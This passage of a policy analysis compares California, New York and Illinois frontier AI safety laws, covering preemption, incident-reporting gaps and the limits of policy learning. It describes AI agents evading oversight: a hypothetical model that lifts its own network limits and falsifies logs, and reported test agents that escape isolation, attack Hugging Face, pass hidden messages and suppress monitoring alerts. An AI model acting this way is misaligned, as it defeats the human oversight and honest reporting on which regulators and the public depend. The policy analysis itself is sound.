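The quotation is weaker evidence than Frazier suggests. A law can protect both a state's own residents and people elsewhere, as a limit on factory smoke does when the wind blows toward a neighboring state. Weak rules also affect people in other states, since a dangerous model released by a developer in a state with no safety law could harm Californians, who have no vote there. People who dislike California's rules are also represented in Congress, which can override those rules.

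Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025) that the idea of states as laboratories fails when one or two large states set the rule for everyone. He cites a 1997 article by the law professor Dan Burk, who pointed out that if internet companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, no other state can try lighter regulation.

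This is a serious problem for policy learning. In the heater example, manufacturers put the safety switch in every heater, which left researchers with no state to compare. But Thierer wants Congress to preempt state regulation of frontier models and put federal agencies in charge, and a single federal rule would remove the comparison just as completely. Thierer's better argument for federal control is that state officials lack access to classified intelligence about AI risks.

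Thierer also calls the large states' standards heavy-handed, but that description is harder to apply to the frontier AI laws that have passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's review of legislation through June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals made little progress, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A national standard that requires only what companies already do adds little burden, but it may not achieve much.

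### What the pork case settled

The Supreme Court considered a similar objection in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld California's ban on pork from cruelly confined pigs. Producers estimated that the law would raise farm production costs by 9.2 percent, according to the edited opinion in Barnett and Blackman (2023). California imports almost all its pork, so most of that cost would fall on farms in other states.

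The producers conceded that the law treated Californian and outside farms alike, but they asked the Court to adopt an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere. The Court refused, reasoning that almost every state law has some effect beyond the state's borders and that companies selling in a state must normally obey its laws. Even the four justices who dissented in part did not support the producers' rule. The ruling makes Frazier's argument hard to win under the dormant Commerce Clause, and Frazier acknowledges that the constitutional basis for limiting such laws is unsettled.

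The justices disagreed much more about the *Pike* test, which weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. Justices Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought no court could weigh producers' costs against Californians' moral objection to cruelty. The other six did not accept that limit. Five justices, Barrett and the four partial dissenters, thought the producers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden. The producers still lost because Barrett would not weigh that burden against the law's benefits, and Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan did not think it was substantial.

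A challenge to an AI safety law could therefore turn out differently. Preventing deaths and economic damage is easier to compare with compliance costs than preventing cruelty to pigs is, so Barrett might be willing to weigh the law's benefits against its costs. The challenger would still have to show that the burden clearly exceeded the local benefits. That would be difficult if the law only made a few very large companies publish documents and report incidents, and easier if it delayed the release of models nationwide.

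The Court also distinguished pork from transportation, where it has sometimes struck down state rules that did not discriminate. "Pigs are not trucks or trains", Gorsuch wrote. Frazier worries that AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user across many websites, might have to identify themselves differently in each state. An agent facing incompatible rules would resemble the truck with the wrong mudguards, and its developer would probably have a stronger case than a developer objecting to a single state's influence.

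Denning (2023) says in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* that the extraterritoriality rule is dead but the dormant Commerce Clause still applies. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, likewise argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that the clause still limits state AI laws. Challengers could also invoke other parts of the Constitution. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested three, according to the Federalist Society, including the clause that requires states to respect one another's laws and court judgments. In January 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to bring constitutional challenges to state AI laws (*Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026).

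## What do the state frontier AI laws require, and how much do they differ?

The amount of duplicate work the three frontier AI laws cause depends on how much they overlap. All three grew out of the debate over SB 1047, a stricter California bill that state senator Scott Wiener wrote and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million, and to some expensive modified versions, according to CSIS. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have put duties on outside auditors and required companies that provide computing clusters to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the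 time.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. This objection applies equally to the law he signed a year later, which also covers only very large models. AI companies had fought SB 1047 hard, and the later law differs mainly in requiring much less of them.

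After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report recommended that developers disclose more about how they manage risk, and that outsiders have ways to check those disclosures, such as independent testing of models and legal protection for employees who report problems. Wiener adopted the report's phrase "trust, but verify" when he announced an expanded SB 53 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025).

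Verification requirements were harder to pass than disclosure requirements. In July 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to add a duty to hire outside evaluators, then removed it before final passage. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology companies' lobbying weakened the bill.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers any company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, which is a model trained using more than 10^26 operations. That total includes any later training the developer does on an existing model. The heavier duties apply only to a *large frontier developer*, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

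Outsiders can't easily tell which models exceed the computing threshold. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put only three models above it in May 2026. The true number is probably higher, since companies often keep their computing figures private and the law does not require them to publish any. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

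A large developer's main duty is to publish and follow a *safety framework*, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from its models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

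The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, and how it protects the model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy). It must also cover models that the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

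The law sets no limit on how much risk a company may take. A company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalize it for breaking its framework. This encourages the company to keep its promises, but also to make them vague. Publishing the frameworks helps somewhat, because researchers and competitors can see whose is weakest.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how involved outside evaluators were. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. A company may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes,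 but it generally has to explain why.

All frontier developers, large or not, have to report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognizes four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
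4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The first category leaves a large gap because the theft of a leading model's weights would not be reportable until someone had been hurt. The thieves could use the model for years, and a warning would be much less useful by the time the incident met the definition.

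SB 53 also bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the protected group. An engineer in another department who came across a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

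The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The law sets no civil penalty for a smaller developer that fails to report an incident.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was finished. That version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It also counted more events as incidents, including unauthorized use of a model and the theft or accidental release of its weights, according to National Law Review. Coverage was based on computing costs above $100 million rather than on a company's revenue.

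Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that Hochul has often used such agreements, called chapter amendments, as an alternative to a veto. Hochul wrote in her memorandum that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

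New York's amendments replaced the 2025 text with mostly California's language. They removed the ban on risky releases and the broader list of incidents. The two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are now nearly identical, though the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them fully identical. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A strict New York regulator could use that wording to reject a framework that California would accept.

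New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also created an office to administer the law within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts, and it must pay a share of the office's costs. A developer that fails to file, or files false information, can be fined $1,000 a day. The office can write further rules, for example to require more information after an incident, so New York's requirements could diverge from California's without another vote of the legislature.

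The final act has no whistleblower provisions. CSIS calls their removal a missed opportunity, since they cost little and can give early warning.

### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on July 6, 2026. The House had passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

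The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines California's frameworks, transparency reports and whistleblower rules with New York's 72-hour deadline, disclosure statements and penalties. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of every large developer, starting in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents but may have to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes.

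The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied with its duties, explain any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which people in California and New York will also be able to read.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. This is a reasonable concern about internal controls, where an auditor has to judge whether a company gave its safety staff enough authority. It matters less for specific promises. If a company promises in its framework to test each model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons, an auditor can check whether it ran the tests.

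The auditor checks whether a company complied with its own framework, and the law does not require a separate judgment on whether the model is safe enough. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could do everything it promised and still release something dangerous.

### The three laws compared

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
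| Threshold for the heavier duties | Model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
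| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with copies to the attorney general |
| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

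In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and members of the public cannot sue a developer for violating its safety duties. Companies had good reason to want this limit on private suits after individuals sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law.

### One incident in three states

Suppose a fictional large developer called Larkfield operates in all three states. In March 2028, when every provision is in force, it is using its newest model internally to write software. On Monday, March 6, an engineer notices that the model's activity records do not match the server logs. By 10 a.m. on Tuesday, the safety team has good reason to believe that the model removed limits on its own network access and falsified the records to hide this, materially raising the risk of a major cyberattack. The behavior did not arise in a test designed to provoke it, and nobody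 has been hurt. The team confirms its findings on March 16.

This is a critical safety incident of the fourth kind, and the definition is the same in each state. The deadlines differ:

- **Illinois** starts the 72 hours when the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief, so the report is due by 10 a.m. on Friday, March 10.
- **New York** uses the same test but also mentions 72 hours from the company's determination that an incident occurred. Larkfield could argue that this gives it until March 19, but it would be taking a risk.
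- **California** allows 15 days from discovery. That means March 22 if Larkfield discovered the incident on Tuesday, or March 31 if discovery required confirmation.

Larkfield can avoid these arguments by sending all three states a report on Friday morning. Each state requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use, so the company can write one report for all of them. It sends the report to four recipients because Illinois requires it to go to both its emergency agency and its attorney general. All three states let the company correct the report later. If a state designates an equivalent federal reporting rule, Larkfield could follow that rule instead.

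Illinois's short deadline is a burden because the company must report while it is still working out what happened. But once the company has met that deadline, having 15 days to report in California helps it little.

Other duties overlap in a similar way. If Larkfield changes its framework after the incident, it can satisfy all three laws by posting one new version on its website with one explanation. It sends its next summary of internal risks to three agencies instead of one. In the earlier cost model for differing state laws, nearly all of this work carries over from state to state. The Illinois audit is a large additional expense, but it isn't duplication, because no other state requires one.

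The penalties do add up across states. Suppose Larkfield's framework had promised to stop using any model that deceived its monitors, but managers kept this one running. Each of the three attorneys general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, or $3 million in total. The total for a repeat violation could reach $7 million, because New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million each. Even $7 million is only 1.4 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

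The engineer who noticed the mismatch has different protection in each state. California's AI law protects the engineer only if assessing or handling such risks is part of the job. The Illinois act has special rules for employees with those duties, but it also amended the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of the act in good faith. The engineer could therefore report, with protection, that managers had broken the framework by keeping the model running. New York's AI law protects neither the engineer nor the safety team. Other employment laws might help in California and New York.

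In this example, Larkfield never has to break one state's law to obey another's. Problems are most likely to arise if the states interpret the requirements differently. The fourth category depends on whether deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and New York's office could decide that an event qualifies when California's decides it does not. Larkfield would then have to report more events in New York than in California, but California would not stop it from doing so.

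### Why the texts are so similar

New York's law repeats California's definitions of a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word, along with some of the legislature's stated reasons for acting. It also has a cross-reference that appears to be left over from California's law. The clause that keeps summaries of internal risks confidential refers to New York's transparency section. California put the duty to submit those summaries in its transparency section, but New York moved it to the reporting section.

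Illinois borrowed just as openly from California's SB 53. According to the Illinois General Assembly, a February 2026 bill proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute, similar to the CalCompute cluster planned in SB 53. The bill had the same name as the law Illinois later passed and came from the senator who sponsored that law, but the law did not include the cluster.

New York also influenced California. SB 53 resembled the bill New York's legislature had already passed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois had earlier appeared in California's SB 1047. According to CSIS, legislators in different states coordinated their work. Advocates also worked in more than one state. The California Legislature lists the Secure AI Project among SB 53's sponsors, and the group's policy director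 then worked on the Illinois bill. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the three laws as "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set".

New York and Illinois borrowed from California's law before there was good evidence that it worked. Hochul agreed to the changes in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Pritzker signed the Illinois law six months after SB 53 took effect, when California had not yet published any figures on incidents. California's first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027.

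Political convenience explains most of the change in New York. Hochul wanted a narrower bill, legislators wanted her to sign one, and California had a text that another Democratic governor had already accepted after a long fight with the industry. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Copying it also addressed the complaint that rules differed between states. Hochul may have sincerely thought the original bill was too vague, but clarifying it would not have required dropping the ban on risky releases.

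Industry's wish for uniformity is easier to see in Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. An OpenAI representative told a Senate committee in April 2026 that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan OpenAI published in June for Congress to adopt the substance of the three laws and then preempt the states. Similar state laws help that plan by giving Congress a text to copy.

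Illinois's sponsors wanted to stay close to the other two laws because they hoped the three states could set a national standard without Congress. Lawmakers estimated that the three make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Despite this goal, Illinois's law differed from the others by including an audit, which part of the industry opposed. The idea goes back to the verification that California's experts had recommended, but California's legislature had dropped it, so Illinois had no results from that state to learn from.

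Legislators learned from the veto of SB 1047 that a governor might reject a shutdown requirement and duties on computing providers, and from SB 53 that disclosure requirements could pass. Other states had modeled their privacy laws on Virginia's for a similar reason. The main difference is that an Amazon lobbyist reportedly wrote Virginia's bill, while a legislator developed SB 53 with advocates and drew on an expert report. Companies then pushed to narrow SB 53.

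### What has not passed

No state has enacted SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and CSIS found that newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all left it out. California Governor Newsom revived some other parts of the bill in a September 2026 order to state agencies, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and announced next steps on mandatory standards in November.

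Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending in June 2026. Michigan's would require independent audits, as Illinois does, but would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. It would also cover cheaper models, applying to any developer that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on its models over the previous year. CSIS thinks the drafters had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only about $6 million to train, although the work leading up to it probably cost far more.

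The Massachusetts bill closely follows California's law, with the same revenue threshold, the same 15-day deadline and no mandatory audit. It had not passed by June, while Illinois was about to enact a stricter law almost unanimously. CSIS's general finding that modest bills succeed and demanding ones fail is therefore only a rough guide. The Illinois bill had the support of two leading developers and a legislature willing to act quickly, which may have mattered more than how much it required.

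## Have the state AI laws produced any learning yet?

California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. California's experience has exposed a large gap in the law's incident-reporting rule but has not shown whether the law makes AI development safer. The best evidence so far came from outside the reporting system the law created.

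### What SB 53 has made public

The published safety frameworks are the law's most visible result, but the largest developers already had them. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page through which developers file their reports, says that major developers had voluntarily made publishing a framework standard practice, though not all disclosed enough. The main change is that California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework. To find out whether the frameworks also improved, researchers would have to compare versions from before and after January 2026 and account for changes that companies made because their models had become more dangerous.

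In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation that a company had violated California's new AI safety law. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it a high cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project said the framework required extra safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. But it called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive test for whether a model can work that way (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

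The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it has not announced a penalty. Whoever is right, the dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. A company can interpret an unclear promise in its own favor, and outsiders may lack the test results to prove it wrong.

There is even less public information about incidents. By early December, the state had not published a count of the reports it had received. SB 53 exempts those reports from public records requests, along with companies' summaries of the risks from using models internally, according to the legislative digest reproduced by Sidley. The first annual summary, due in January, will contain only anonymized and combined information. At a hearing on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually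 complying with SB 53".

### An attack that OpenAI did not have to report

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking skills in a supposedly isolated environment, with some safety filters switched off. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

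At the August hearing, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Since the attack caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, it could qualify only under the category for models that deceive their developers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through that category's conditions soon after the attack:

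- **Deception of the developer.** The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but nobody outside the company yet knew whether they had tried to hide it.
- **Behavior that the test was not designed to provoke.** The attack probably met this condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- **A materially higher catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest condition to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

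The evidence of deception became stronger after the official testified. In late August, METR, a research group that OpenAI allowed to investigate, reported that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. But OpenAI could still argue that the attack did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, and that alone would be enough to avoid the duty to report.

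The emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Some limit is sensible, because a state agency could not usefully read about every failed test. But a law on losing control of AI should bring events like hundreds of agents attacking another company to the state's attention. SB 53 also did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

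The state would not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway, since the law requires little more than a short description. METR's investigation was far more detailed, but OpenAI limited its scope. It covered 18 days beginning on June 26, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded.

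This is the most useful lesson from SB 53 so far. The wording of the law explains why OpenAI did not have to report, so finding the gap did not require a comparison with another state.

### How California responded

On September 18, Governor Newsom signed an executive order directing state agencies to recommend stronger rules and to speed up work on two new laws about AI audits. The recommendations came out on November 18 and have drawn more attention than the two laws, but they are not yet binding.

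| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order N-9-26 | In force, but directs only state agencies | Speeds up the audit laws and asks for recommendations |
| SB 813 | Law | Lets the state approve independent organizations to assess AI systems, with criteria due by May 1, 2027 |
| AB 1405 | Law | Requires AI auditors to register and meet standards for independence and reporting, starting in 2029 |
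| November 18 recommendations | Proposals | Would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing, widen incident reporting, let the state order an emergency shutdown and let it cap AI that designs its own successors |

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 gives companies a modest reason to hire one, because a court can consider the audit if someone later sues over harm from an AI system. Passing the audit does not settle whether the company is liable.

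*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) labels the shutdown authority and the other main proposals "NEW", which makes them sound more settled than they are. The legislature would have to pass them, and a new governor takes office in January. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would usually take effect in January 2028, though legislators could make it effective sooner with a two-thirds vote.

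The order and the recommendations responded to the summer's incidents, but the audit laws began earlier. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) analyzed an early version of the California bill a year before the Hugging Face attack. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that Connecticut and Virginia had also enacted laws on independent verification of AI before California did.

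OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, also changed its position after the attack and asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He may be right, but because the bill was vetoed, nobody saw how companies or officials would have applied it.

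*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, presents the law as a way to gather evidence. Legislating too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to manage and disclose their risks while officials check what they say. The report concludes that California needs to improve its ability to evaluate AI systems, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of its writers has since joined the state's emergency office, and another has joined Anthropic.

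The Carnegie account describes what the law was meant to do more accurately than what happened in its first year. Most of what the public learned about the Hugging Face attack came from the victim, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and investigators OpenAI chose to let in. Where companies did not have to file reports, officials had none to check.

SB 53 is also hard to correct, because only the legislature can change its definitions. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favors stronger federal rules, criticized this before the law took effect. By contrast, California's emissions board could revise its electric-car quotas itself, and the state's motor vehicle department could replace its flawed takeover reports.

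The fourth condition for learning is that another government changes course because of what happened. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way California does, so their laws will take effect with the same gap unless legislators amend them first. Illinois's governor signed that state's law ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so its legislators could not have taken it into account. In September, lawmakers from all three states jointly asked AI companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). That suggests they are following the same events, but their request does not close the gap in the laws. If New York or Illinois widened its definition and cited the Hugging Face attack, that would be clear evidence of learning between states.

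### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other is public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers a community, such as polluting a river. The page does not list SB 53 as a ground.

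Some of the allegations resemble violations of SB 53. The state says that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its published framework or making misleading statements about complying with it. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, the state could in principle use a violation of SB 53 to support its case.

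The older laws may have appealed to Bonta because they offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation. But Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give full details despite subpoenas. OpenAI replied that it had cooperated constructively and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. If the figure is right, California learned about dozens of incidents by investigating a company after a public attack. A reporting law should make such investigations less necessary.

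The suit also makes it harder to measure what SB 53 achieved. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July, but it could have done so because of SB 53, the lawsuit, the public criticism or its own alarm at what the agents did. Other developers saw the same events, so comparing OpenAI with them would not isolate the law's effect.

### Colorado replaced its law before it started

In May 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI, meaning systems that play a substantial part in decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. It required the developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before February 2026, when it was due to take effect. They could not agree on changes, and in August 2025 they postponed it to June 30, 2026. In May 2026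 they replaced it with another law, SB 26-189. The original act had also faced a federal legal challenge.

Because the 2024 act never took effect, there is no evidence of whether it would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost. Claims on both sides remain untested. The Chamber of Commerce's estimate of national job losses, for example, rested on a projection of how much the act would lower Colorado's productivity. Two or three years with the act in effect could have shown whether that projection was reasonable.

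A law can change behavior before it takes effect, since companies need time to prepare. Some may have tested their hiring software for bias in 2025 to be ready for the original deadline. But the governor was asking for changes and legislators were discussing a delay, so many companies had good reason to wait. If researchers found little change in that period, they would learn almost nothing about what companies would have done under a law they expected to have to obey.

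Colorado's legislators did learn from the two years of argument. Companies told them which duties seemed unclear or expensive, and the repeated delays revealed how little support the act had as written. This can help another state draft a bill that survives. Legislators learned similar things from the veto of SB 1047. A state that now drops a similar bill because Colorado's failed will have learned about the act's politics but not its effects.

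Colorado's narrower 2021 law on insurers' algorithms provides better evidence about this kind of rule, because regulators have applied it since 2023.

### Why the effects on safety will be hard to measure

SB 53's heavier duties apply to only a handful of frontier developers, so one company's decision to hire a better security team could change the average more than the law does. Romanosky and colleagues could study breach-notification laws because they had identity theft complaints from 50 states over eight years.

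Those companies also sell the same models everywhere. If SB 53 led a developer to make a model safer, people in Ohio would benefit as much as people in California, so a comparison of the two states would show no effect, as in the heater example. The New York and Illinois laws will add little variation, because their main requirements are nearly the same as California's.

Comparing the years before and after the law is not much better. AI systems became far more capable in 2026, and companies gave them more freedom to act, so incidents might have increased even if the law was helping.

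Catastrophes are also too rare to count. Suppose that without a law there is a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and that the law would cut this to 1 percent if it works. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is then:

- 0.98^10, or about 82 percent, if the law does not work
- 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, if it does

Ten quiet years are likely whether or not the law works, so someone who initially gave it a 50 percent chance of working should raise that to only about 53 percent, even though the law's benefit in this example is large.

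Less serious incidents happen more often and could provide better evidence. But reports might rise because companies were having more failures, looking for them more carefully or interpreting the law more broadly. Officials would also need to know how much each company used its agents, just as they need mileage to interpret crash counts. Eighty losses of control in a thousand tests would be much more alarming than eighty in a billion.

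Finally, confidentiality keeps outsiders from checking the results. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That sounds close to the deception SB 53 covers, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported it to the state or decided it did not have to. Some secrecy is justified because a report might describe a flaw that attackers could use. The state could still publish how many reports it received, how many it thought were incomplete and how long companies took to file.

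### What states can still learn about procedures

These obstacles apply mainly to measuring safety. States can learn how to run a reporting system or an audit without waiting for a catastrophe. California learned this way when it discovered the gap in its definition.

Officials could start by comparing reporting deadlines, since New York and Illinois will require reports much sooner than California does. A company may send all three states the same early report, which would make that comparison impossible. Officials could still check how often companies later corrected their early reports, and whether the corrections were important enough to justify a later deadline.

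The states could also test the definition before the next real attack. They could write twenty fictional incidents, some based on the summer's events, and ask each developer and each agency which ones it would report. If their answers differed on half the incidents, the definition would be too unclear. This test would cost little. Insurance regulators are already doing something similar in their twelve-state trial of questions about AI.

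Audits offer a better comparison, because Illinois will require them every year from 2028 while California leaves them voluntary. The comparison can show how much audits cost and whether auditors find broken promises that companies had not disclosed. It cannot show whether audits make Illinois safer than California, because the same companies operate in both states. If auditors found nothing over several years that the public did not already know, California would have a reason to keep audits voluntary or to give auditors more to examine.

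States can learn most about the regulators, because different regulators oversee the same companies. California relies on its emergency office and New York on its financial regulator. When both receive a report of the same incident, states should be able to see which office asks better questions, gets answers sooner and passes a warning to people who can use it. A faster or more expert office would be worth copying even without proof that it had prevented a disaster.

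To make these comparisons, agencies would have to share what they receive. SB 53 limits access to companies' internal risk summaries to staff with a specific need to know, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Arnold and Llerena argue that such restrictions can leave important warnings inside a state agency that lacks the authority or expertise to act on them.

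## How could authority over frontier AI be divided between Washington and the states?

States can compare their results only if Congress leaves their laws in place. Since 2025, the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried several times to limit state AI laws. The early attempts included no national standard to replace them. More recent bills would create a federal regulator for frontier AI, but differ in how much regulation states could add.

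### The moratorium that the Senate rejected

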